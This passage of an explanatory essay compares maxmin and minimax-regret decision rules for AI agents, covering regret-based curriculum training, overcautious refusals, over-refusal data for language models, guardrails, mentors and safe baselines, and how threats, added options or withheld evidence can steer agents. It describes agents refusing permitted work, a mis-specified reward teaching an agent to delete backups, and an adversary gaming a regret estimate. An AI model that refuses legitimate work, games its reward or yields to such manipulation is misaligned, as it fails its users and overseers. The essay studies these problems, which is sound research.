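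The main failure was in Keys and Chests. A program calculated the exact regrets by working out the best possible return on each level. In the more realistic version, regret was estimated as the highest return any attempt had earned on the level, minus the agent's current average. Agents rarely earn a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so this estimate missed much of the regret there. ACCEL then trained the agent on the wrong levels and did worse than training on random levels.

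The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. Regret-based training also misgeneralized when the training mix had no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's changes couldn't create any. When the changes could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL found distinguishing levels by itself and prevented the problem. This is another case of misspecification. If the file-deleting agent's simulator can't produce a job that affects the payroll system, no choice of adversary will prepare the agent for one.

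The reward must also be correct on rare levels, and errors there may do more harm under regret-based training. Suppose the simulator mistakenly gives the agent extra reward for deleting backups on one level in 10,000. An agent trained on random levels would seldom see that level. But an agent that leaves the backups alone has high regret there, so a regret-maximising adversary would keep choosing the level until the agent learned to delete them. As a possible remedy, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests future work that applies minimax regret to the reward itself, with the adversary choosing how closely the measured reward tracks the true one.

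### Unsolvable levels under maxmin

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the same methods with an adversary that stored the levels where the agent's return was lowest. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they practised on levels where they never earned reward and had nothing to learn from.

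This is partly a fault of the rule. If the best achievable return on some level is zero, every policy has a worst case of zero, so maxmin ranks a mouse that stands still as highly as one that always finds the cheese. More generally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can satisfy maxmin while earning no more on any other level than the best achievable return on the worst one.

Removing the unsolvable levels would change this a great deal. A mouse that reaches the cheese on the last of its 128 steps still earns about 0.88, because the task discounts later rewards only slightly. If every level were solvable, a maxmin policy would have to earn at least 0.88 on all of them, which means reaching the cheese at least 88% of the time wherever it was. Most of the trouble therefore comes from the designer's choice of levels. Training might still stall, though, because the adversary would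 pick levels that the agent can't yet solve. A path-finding program can identify unsolvable mazes, but Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that identifying unsolvable levels is often intractable in complex environments.

### Regret stagnation

Regret-based training avoids unsolvable levels, but it can get stuck on levels where the agent has to guess. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. Suppose some levels are T-shaped mazes with a goal at the end of one arm, and the agent can't tell which arm. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0, while an agent that knew where the goal was would get 1. The regret therefore stays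 at 1 however long the agent trains.

Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Even an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. The adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, and the agent stops learning. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze satisfies minimax regret just as well as one that guesses in T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze.

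The second agent's policy dominates the first's, since it is as good on T-mazes and better everywhere else. Manski's argument that minimax regret avoids dominated choices doesn't rule out the first policy, because both policies have the same maximum regret.

Theorem 2 has the same weakness when the agent can't see everything about the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that its error bound grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret on the adversary's worst mix and the unavoidable regret in deployment. With T-mazes in training and only ordinary mazes in deployment, the difference is 1, which is more than the 0.9 an agent can earn in an ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

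Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule that breaks such ties in stages:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the mix of levels that the adversary settles on.
2. Fix what the policy does after every history that can occur on those levels.
3. Apply minimax regret to the remaining levels, changing only what the policy does after other histories.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

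The result is called a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. Each stage keeps the original bound on regret, and the largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise. In the maze example, the first stage sets how the agent guesses in T-mazes. The second trains it on ordinary mazes, which look different from T-mazes from the start.

Their algorithm for this is ReMiDi. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see the answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one. On the others the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times larger. Random guessing has an expected regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, whereas regret is at most 2 when it is visible. Ordinary regret-based training therefore used almost only levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. The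 ReMiDi agent did equally well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

In another test, simulated robots had to learn to walk, but the adversary could also choose levels that required an arbitrary action without showing the robot which one. Across four robot designs, ReMiDi's average scores were between 193 and 344, compared with between −50 and 148 for ordinary regret-based training and training with a return-minimising adversary.

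Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to show the problem, and they say it hasn't mattered much in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy could do well on every level. Errors in the regret estimates also kept adversaries from concentrating on the levels with the highest true regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. Their method requires knowing in advance which histories can occur on which levels, and that would be hard to work out for an agent in a complicated environment.

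### Estimating regret

Most practical estimates of regret rely on some agent having already done well. PAIRED needs an antagonist that succeeds, and the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests needs at least one good past attempt. If a level is solvable but no agent has solved it, its estimated regret can be zero, and the adversary then ignores the level.

Mead and colleagues found that common estimates also favour levels that the agent already solves often. They used mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal, so the agent must first fetch a key. Few random mazes are blocked this way, and agents trained by prioritised level replay with the usual estimates did extremely poorly on them.

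Their new estimate is based on opportunities that the agent reached and then wasted. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.2 at the start of a level, later reaches a position from which it expects 0.7, and then fails. If the level has no randomness and these expectations are accurate, a policy could reach that position every time, so the best achievable return is at least 0.7 and the regret is at least 0.5. The replay methods chose levels better with this estimate, and replay using it performed best of the existing methods on the key mazes.

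Agents did even better when Mead and colleagues combined the estimate with an adversary that builds each part of the maze as the agent comes to see it. The advantage grew in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long. The agent's expectations can also be too high on unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the estimate to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This change brings back the original weakness on the hardest solvable levels.

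Other researchers have replaced regret with "learnability", the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels. The score favours levels that the agent solves about half the time, so training no longer aims for minimax regret. If a level is always solvable and the agent succeeds 1% of the time, regret is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but learnability is only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a success rate of one half. Learnability may be a good guide to what an agent can learn next, but it does not protect against rare failures. It also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes.

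An adversary can also exploit a bad estimate of regret. *PROWL* (2026) trains a world model, which predicts what an agent will see next, against an adversary that looks for situations the model predicts badly. In one version, the adversary learned to keep the estimated regret high by thrashing the camera about, which taught the model nothing useful.

Regret-based training has recently spread to language models. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) use programs that generate reasoning problems of adjustable difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times, and the estimated regret is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. One success in eight attempts therefore gives a regret of 7/8. Training then concentrates on program settings with high average regret, tries small changes to them, and samples some settings at random. Across five kinds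 of task and three model families, this beat training on a fixed set of problems. The largest gains came in long training runs, with a score of 71.8 against 33.3 on one task.

This result is good evidence that regret helps to choose useful training problems. It is much weaker evidence about minimax regret as a decision rule, because Faro and colleagues measure a model's average score over all difficulty settings, not its largest regret. Their estimate of regret also falls from 7/8 to zero when the model goes from one success in eight attempts to none, so a problem can drop out of training just as the model gets worse at it.

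## When does each rule make an AI too cautious or make it refuse?

An agent using maxmin refuses whenever refusing has the best worst case, even if the advantage is tiny and another act could do far more good. An agent using minimax regret refuses less readily, because it counts the benefit it would give up. But it still refuses when the possible harm is greater than that benefit and it has no easy way to check. Several methods make worst-case agents more willing to act, but most need something the agent may not have, such as a reliable mentor or a good policy to fall back on.

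### The payoff of refusing

In the file-deleting example, a maxmin agent refuses because refusing scores 0 under both models, while checking could score −1. Scoring refusal at 0 assumes that it leaves things as they were, which is wrong if someone needs the work done. Suppose the company is running out of disk space, so refusing a safe job scores −2. That becomes the worst case for refusing, and the maxmin agent checks first. It does the same whenever refusing a safe job scores below −1. An agent using minimax regret checks in both cases, and would refuse only if refusing scored more than 4.5 under both models.

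Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the same problem for a robot that is unsure which reward function its designer intended. If the designer's encoding makes one act worth zero under every candidate reward function, a worst-case planner picks that act unless another is better under every candidate. They point out that the zero point is usually arbitrary. A designer who gives refusal a payoff of zero out of habit can therefore have a large, unintended effect on how often the AI refuses.

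Penalizing refusals can also make an agent too willing to proceed. If a maxmin agent has no way to check, it will proceed only when the penalty for refusing a safe job exceeds 20. It will then proceed even if the hazard is almost certain, because it considers only the worst case of each act. A small penalty works in the original example because the agent can check instead of refusing.

### Models in which nothing helps

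A single hopeless model can also make a maxmin agent refuse. Suppose that, in a third model, the company's storage is failing and nearly all its data will be lost tonight. The agent can't prevent this, but any work it does on the server slightly delays the rescue of the rest.

| Act | Safe | Hazard | Failing storage | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −20 | −50 | −50 | 20 |
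| Check first | 6 | −1 | −50 | −50 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −49 | −49 | 10 |

The maxmin agent refuses, and would still refuse if checking were worth a million under both of the other models. A penalty of 2 for refusing a safe job no longer helps, because the safe column no longer affects the choice. An agent using minimax regret still checks, because every act scores within 1 of the best act when the storage is failing.

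Hopeless models can also make a maxmin agent less cautious. If deleting the files freed some space for the rescue, so that proceeding scored −49 and the other acts −50, the agent would delete them without checking because of a difference of 1 in a case where it can do almost nothing. Unsolvable levels caused similar problems when researchers trained agents with maxmin.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem if it treats the failing storage as a separate hypothesis with a low prior, like the server fire. With a prior of 5%, and the remaining probability divided between the routine and open hypotheses as before, checking is worth about 1.9 and refusing about −2.5.

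### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case caution in another experiment with their infra-Bayesian agent. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. A safe world has only these rewards, but in a risky world, each pull of the arm with the higher success rate has a small chance of a reward of −1,000.

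The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was which, but it put no probability on the world being risky. The Bayesian agents did put a probability on this, which was sometimes badly wrong. The Bayesian results below are for agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
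| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that each pull of a trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. A trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the cautious arm. In a safe world, the cautious arm is worse by 0.4 per round.

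Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm is which, it plays the tempting one only if it thinks the probability of a risky world is below 4%. The Bayesian agent that did so badly gave risky worlds a prior of 1% when their true share was 99%. With a prior of 5% or 50%, it would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from an overconfident prior, but a less confident prior would have prevented the same failure.

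The infra-Bayesian agent still had a few catastrophes, because it had to try the arms to find out which was the trap. Since it plans for a risky world, it treats a run of rewards from one arm as a reason to avoid that arm. In a safe world this leads it to the worse arm, where it stays and never learns that the better arm is harmless.

That caution raises the average loss when risky worlds are rare. The Bayesian agent with a 1% prior loses about 600 per run in risky worlds, but if only one world in a hundred is risky, those losses add only about 6 to its average. The infra-Bayesian agent loses nearly 40 in almost every run.

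### When minimax regret is cautious too

An agent using minimax regret would hardly be bolder in this experiment. Aryal and colleagues didn't test one, but its choice follows from the same payoffs. Suppose it knows which arm is which and plays a single round. If it plays the tempting arm with probability q, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − q) in a safe world and 9.6q in a risky one. Its worst-case expected regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = 0.04, so it plays the tempting arm only 4% of the time, or never if it can't randomise.

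Over 100 rounds, the agent can stop playing the tempting arm as soon as a catastrophe reveals the trap, so it can take slightly more risk. The best plan is to commit to the tempting arm in about 6% of runs and play only the cautious arm in the rest. The largest expected regret of this plan is about 37.5, compared with 40 for always playing the cautious arm.

Suppose an agent can only act or refuse. Acting gains B if all is well and loses H if it isn't, while refusing has a value of 0. An agent using minimax regret acts with probability B/(B + H), or refuses outright if it can't randomise and H is larger than B. If the file-deleting agent had no way to check, its largest regret would be 20 for proceeding and 10 for refusing, so it would refuse. It helps the user in the original example only because it can check easily. An agent asked for help with something that might cause a catastrophe often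 can't, and minimax regret then makes it refuse almost as reliably as maxmin does.

Randomising would be riskier here than in the original example, because the agent would proceed without checking a third of the time rather than 13% of the time.

Maxmin is sometimes less cautious than minimax regret. When the company had already wasted enough money on storage, the maxmin agent deleted the files without checking, while the minimax regret agent still checked.

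### Narrowing the set of models

The most direct way to keep maxmin from being too cautious is to drop models that the evidence has made improbable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that updates a prior over its models by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, then applies maxmin to those models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. The paper cites experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good, so the set of models needs some limit.

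A fixed cut-off can make the agent's behaviour change abruptly, though. Suppose the file-deleting agent uses β = 0.95 with its original two models. If the hazard has a probability of 6%, both models are in the set and the agent refuses. If the probability falls to 4%, the set contains only the safe model and the agent deletes the files without checking. The agent never checks first, whatever the probability, although checking is the sensible compromise. An agent with more models would usually change its behaviour more gradually.

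*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of theories for a guardrail, a separate program that can block an agent's actions. The guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts for an action, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold, regardless of the benefit. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories.

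Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays there, the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm. But the set may have to be very wide. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten arms whose average rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, which gave 1,024 equally probable theories. For a 95% guarantee, α must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000.

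A reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the episode. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions.

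The theoretical guarantee was pessimistic, because at larger values of α the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem required. But most of those overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Relaxing the set therefore weakened protection where the agent most needed it. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

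### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has such a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent decides whether to act or ask as follows:

1. It calculates the highest worst-case value that any policy can guarantee over its set of models.
2. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would achieve in that world.
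3. It lets the mentor choose the act if the mentor's value exceeds the guaranteed value by more than a random margin. It also does so if the guaranteed value is zero.

The last condition covers models in which nothing helps. If every policy has a worst case of zero, maxmin gives the agent no reason to prefer one act to another, so it asks. This works only if asking is a separate rule. If asking were just a fourth act for the file-deleting agent, and taking up someone's time lowered the payoff by 0.1 under the hazard, a maxmin agent would still refuse.

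Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any particular event. For any event the agent could feasibly detect, its class of models deliberately includes a hopeless one, which matches the true model except that the event reduces all later rewards to zero. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the hopeless model stays in the agent's set, and any policy that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. This result also covers catastrophes the designers never thought of.

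But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A pessimistic agent that has never seen anyone repair a certain fault would probably leave the first repair to its mentor. The required pessimism can also be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this bound at or below 5% requires β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, raising the true model's probability before the agent took over.

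The agent eventually stops being timid. Its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an act with reward 1 and an act with reward ½, and in the long run the agent chooses the better act more than half the time.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models, so they don't cover misspecification. The guarantees are also only asymptotic, with no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The calculations are intractable except for very simple model classes. This agent is best seen as a way to avoid traps when the model class is good.

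*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows why an agent may need a mentor for a long time. The agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. Even a 99.9% chance in each round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand rounds. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

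The result is better when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online methods can learn, because the agent's regret and its rate of asking can then both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states, where the agent applies what it learns in one state to similar states. The file-deleting agent would ask an administrator about the first jobs of each kind and later handle similar ones alone. That seems more practical than extreme pessimism, as long as the agent can recognise when a new job is really similar to an old one.

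### Comparing with a safe baseline

An agent may also have an existing policy that people already trust. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, measure each new policy against that baseline instead of against the best achievable policy:

- baseline regret: choose a to maximise [min over m of (u(a, m) − u(baseline, m))].

The baseline always scores zero, so if the true model is in the set, the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline. It also can't be more cautious than the baseline unless the extra caution helps under every model.

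Baseline regret handles hopeless models well. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a part of the problem that the agent understands. Another part adds or subtracts 10 whichever policy the agent follows, so the new policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10. A standard safety test rejects the new policy because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10. Baseline regret accepts the new policy because it compares the two policies under the same model, and the new policy earns 1 more each time.

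The result depends heavily on the baseline, however. For the file-deleting agent with its original two models, the smallest gains over each possible baseline are:

| Baseline | Proceed | Check first | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −20 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Check first | −19 | 0 | −6 | Check first |
| Proceed | 0 | −4 | −10 | Proceed |

Under baseline regret, the agent always does what the baseline does, because no other act is better under both models. If a designer treats refusal as the safe baseline, the rule is the same as maxmin and the agent still refuses. If the company's existing practice is to delete files without checking, the agent keeps doing so. Baseline regret helps only when the agent can improve on the baseline under every model it considers.

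Such improvements are easier to find in problems with many steps, where the agent can follow the baseline except in the parts it understands. Randomising can also help, as it can under the other worst-case rules. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the model is accurate wherever the agent follows the baseline. In a simulated customer-service problem, the approximation did much better than the standard methods when data were scarce. It was also the best method in most cases in a simulation of buying, storing and selling electricity.

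### When the goal is uncertain

An agent can also be too cautious because it doubts its reward function rather than its model of the world. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the places they had in mind. Since those places had no lava, rewards that heavily penalise lava explain the designer's choice as well as rewards that ignore it.

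The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit this evidence and plans for the worst of them. In simulations it avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally. But it would also avoid anything else the designer hadn't considered, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The robot has no evidence that gold is good, so in the worst case gold is as bad as lava.

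How often such a robot refuses to move depends on what it compares its plans with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting position.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
- **Typical behaviour in training.** The robot tries to produce the same kind of results that the written reward produced there. This worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map.
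- **The other available routes.** The robot subtracts a smoothed maximum of the rewards that all routes would earn under each candidate reward function. This makes the rule close to minimax regret.

Using the starting position as the baseline is equivalent to using refusal, and it causes the same problem. Training behaviour is a more useful baseline, but only when the new situation still allows that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to progress, since an AI can't learn from any baseline whether an unfamiliar object is lava or gold.

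### Needless refusals by language models

Developers don't build current language models to apply either rule, so we can't use their refusal rates to estimate how often a maxmin or minimax-regret agent would refuse. We can use them to check whether models that refuse more are also safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 older models with publicly available weights. How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%.

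If Airavata's refusals came from careful attention to worst cases, it should have refused the harmful requests more reliably. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models refuse too much because they react to superficial signs of risk. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help create a website for "debatable content" about freedom of speech.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) found that some models that take spoken input refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They refused less when they also received a written description of the background. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while also refusing fewer harmless ones. Better judgement about which requests are dangerous can therefore reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals, whatever rule a model follows.

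The closest recent case to deliberate worst-case caution was a decision made by a company rather than a model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. A separate classifier detected these queries and sent them to a less capable model. In August, after Anthropic retrained the classifier, it sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model. The weaker model served as a middle option, like checking first. But the original block isn't evidence that Anthropic used maxmin, because a large enough possible harm would also justify it under minimax regret or expected utility.

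Researchers could test for maxmin by raising the benefit of helping with a harmless request while keeping the possible harm the same. An agent using minimax regret or expected utility would become more willing to help. A maxmin agent would refuse as often as before, because the extra benefit doesn't change its worst case.

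## How can an agent that follows each rule be exploited?

Someone who knows which rule an agent follows can make it act against its own interests. An agent that follows either rule will give in to threats, however unlikely they are, and one that follows minimax regret will also give in to promises. Anyone who controls the options of a minimax regret agent can steer its choices. Anyone who controls the evidence can steer an agent that follows either rule, though maxmin agents are easier to steer this way. An agent that changes its plans as it learns may also accept trades that leave it worse off whatever happens. Most defences require the agent to weight its models by probability or commit to a policy in advance.

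### Threats and promises

Suppose a stranger contacts the file-deleting agent and demands a list of the company's customers. Obeying pays −5 under both of the original models. The stranger threatens to do damage worth 1,000 if the agent doesn't obey. If the agent adds a model in which the threat is real, the payoffs are:

| Act | Safe | Hazard | Threat is real | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
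| Proceed | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 995 |
| Check first | 6 | −1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 995 |
| Refuse the job | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 995 |
| Obey | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 15 |

The agent obeys under both rules. Suppose the stranger instead promises a reward, and the agent adds a model in which obeying yields 1,000 and every other act yields 0. A maxmin agent still refuses the job, because the worst case of obeying is still −5. An agent using minimax regret obeys, because every other act now has a regret of 1,000.

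A smaller threat would also work. A maxmin agent obeys any threat of more than 5. An agent using minimax regret obeys threats of more than 20 and promises of more than 15. Randomising hardly helps, since the agent would still obey the original threat or promise about 98.5% of the time.

An expected-utility maximiser would also consider how likely the threat is to be real. If it otherwise gave the hazard a 10% chance, it would obey only if it gave the threat more than about a 1.2% chance of being real. But the stranger can respond by making a bigger threat. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment, described in *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. Nick Bostrom's version uses a promise instead. Balfour explains in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* that the promised reward is so large that paying has the higher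 expected utility even though the victim hardly believes the mugger. A Bayesian can resist if its probability for such claims falls faster than their size grows, but under maxmin or minimax regret a low probability gives no protection once the set includes a model in which the claim is true.

The agent needn't admit every model that a stranger describes, but it then needs a principle for deciding which ones to admit. It can't simply admit every conceivable model, because for each model in which someone punishes disobedience, there is another in which someone punishes obedience just as severely. With both models in the set, obeying and disobeying look equally bad, and the agent would toss a coin under either rule.

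The agent could instead ignore models below some probability. *Pascal's mugging* objects that any such threshold is arbitrary, and that the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so an agent with a threshold between those figures would consider the risk when measuring it per century and ignore it when measuring it per minute. An adversary who knows the threshold also knows how much doubt it needs to create. The newsletter essay *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* argues that an adversary facing a maxmin opponent doesn't need to build a weapon, because a rumour or a planted document can create enough doubt about whether the weapon exists.

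Giving models weights avoids a sharp cut-off. Under Halpern and Leung's weighted regret rule, with the safe model at full weight, the agent would ignore the threat if its weight were below about 1.5%. An infra-Bayesian agent with the earlier "routine" and "open" hypotheses would ignore it if its prior probability were below about 1%. These thresholds are close to the expected-utility maximiser's 1.2%, and all three fall in the same way as the threat grows. So weights protect the agent only about as well as a Bayesian's probabilities would.

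The agent could also ask for proof. Suppose asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and reliably shows whether the stranger is serious. The agent then obeys if the stranger is serious and checks the files if not. Asking reduces the largest regret from 15 to 5 for both the threat and the promise, so an agent using minimax regret asks. A maxmin agent facing the threat obeys at once, because asking first would give it −6 instead of −5 if the threat were real.

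An agent that chooses a whole policy can remove the reason for threatening it. Suppose the stranger can predict the agent's policy and threatens only agents that would obey. An agent that obeys gets −5, while one that ignores threats never receives any, so both rules favour ignoring threats. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* recommends a similar commitment against blackmail by beings who might be simulating our world.

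This defence depends on what the agent believes about the stranger. If the stranger wrongly threatens a defiant agent with probability e, and carries out the threat, a maxmin agent that refuses the job and ignores threats gets −1,000e in the worst case. That is better than −5 only if e is below 0.5%. If the agent cannot rule out a stranger who punishes all defiant agents, whatever their policy, obeying is again the maxmin choice.

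### Control over the menu

Under minimax regret, the option of an audit made the agent refuse instead of check, even though it didn't run the audit. An adversary can also add an option to make the agent less cautious. Suppose a software vendor adds a bulk-deletion tool that gains 30 if the files are safe and loses 400 if there is a hazard. The largest regrets are now 20 for proceeding, 24 for checking, 30 for refusing and 400 for using the tool. Proceeding has the smallest, so the agent deletes the files without checking.

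Randomising doesn't help here, although it partly protected the agent against the audit. If the hazard has a 10% chance, proceeding has an expected regret of 20 and every other act has more, so any mixture has a maximum regret of at least 20. The vendor can make the tool's loss as large as it likes, since the agent won't use the tool.

A maxmin agent would ignore the tool but has a corresponding weakness. An adversary could promise to pay the company 30 if there is a hazard, whatever the agent does. The worst cases become 10 for proceeding, 6 for checking and 0 for refusing, so the maxmin agent deletes the files without checking. The payment doesn't affect an agent using minimax regret.

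One defence for minimax regret is to fix the list of acts used to calculate regret. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish this list from the menu the agent chooses from. If the designer limits the list to proceeding, checking and refusing, then adding the tool or the audit to the menu doesn't change how the agent ranks those three acts. But the agent's regret would then leave out the loss from passing up a better option that the designer hadn't thought of.

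Klaus Nehring argues that robust choice naturally depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This defence is reasonable when the options come from the situation itself, but much weaker when an adversary picks them, because the adversary can then use the context to control what the agent chooses.

### Control over the evidence

*Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a researcher who must report data truthfully but can choose how much to reveal. A policymaker sees the report, considers every distribution consistent with it, and chooses by maxmin.

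In his main example, the policymaker must either treat everyone or treat no one. The population has two equal groups, and people were more likely to receive the treatment in one group than in the other. Per 100 people, the data are:

| Group | Good outcomes without treatment | Good outcomes with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Both | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

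Within each group, whether someone received the treatment was unrelated to how they would respond. The full data therefore show that 25% of the population would have a good outcome without treatment and 12.5% with it, so the policymaker shouldn't treat.

Suppose the researcher wants the policymaker to treat, and reveals only the bottom row. The worst case for either option is that everyone who didn't get it would have had a bad outcome with it. Only 5% of people are then sure to have good outcomes without treatment, compared with 10% with it, so a maxmin policymaker treats everyone. The same report misleads a policymaker who uses minimax regret. Not treating could do worse than treating by up to 55 percentage points, and treating could do worse than not treating by up to 45. This policymaker therefore also treats everyone, or treats with probability 55% if randomising is possible.

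The researcher can also mislead a maxmin policymaker by hiding much less. Suppose the report omits only the outcomes of the ten untreated people in group B. The policymaker then knows that 12.5% of people have a good outcome with treatment, but without treatment the share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Maxmin again recommends treating. Minimax regret doesn't, because treating could fall short of the alternative by as much as 37.5 percentage points, while not treating could fall short by at most 12.5.

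Rosenthal calls a problem manipulable if, whatever the truth is, the researcher can make any act they choose optimal for a maxmin agent by giving a truthful report. He proves that a problem is manipulable exactly when every act has the same worst-case payoff before the report. In that case, every act does as badly as possible under a single distribution. The researcher writes a report that doesn't distinguish this distribution from the true one, so all the acts still have equal worst cases. The report has to hide only one dimension of the data, and every other independent statistic can be public. In treatment problems like this one, the researcher can usually make the intended treatment strictly best, so the result doesn't depend on how the policymaker breaks ties.

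The file-deleting agent is harder to manipulate because its acts have different worst cases. If the true hazard rate is 50%, no truthful report can make a maxmin agent proceed, because the true rate is always among those the agent considers. But someone who wants to stop the job can withhold the agent's records of past jobs. Without them, the agent has to allow for every rate from 0% to 100%, so it refuses even if the true rate is 1%. An agent using minimax regret would check instead.

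Rosenthal proves that in manipulable problems the researcher can choose a report that prevents the policymaker from learning anything beyond its content by considering the researcher's motives. This is because a researcher with the same motives could send the same report under every distribution consistent with it.

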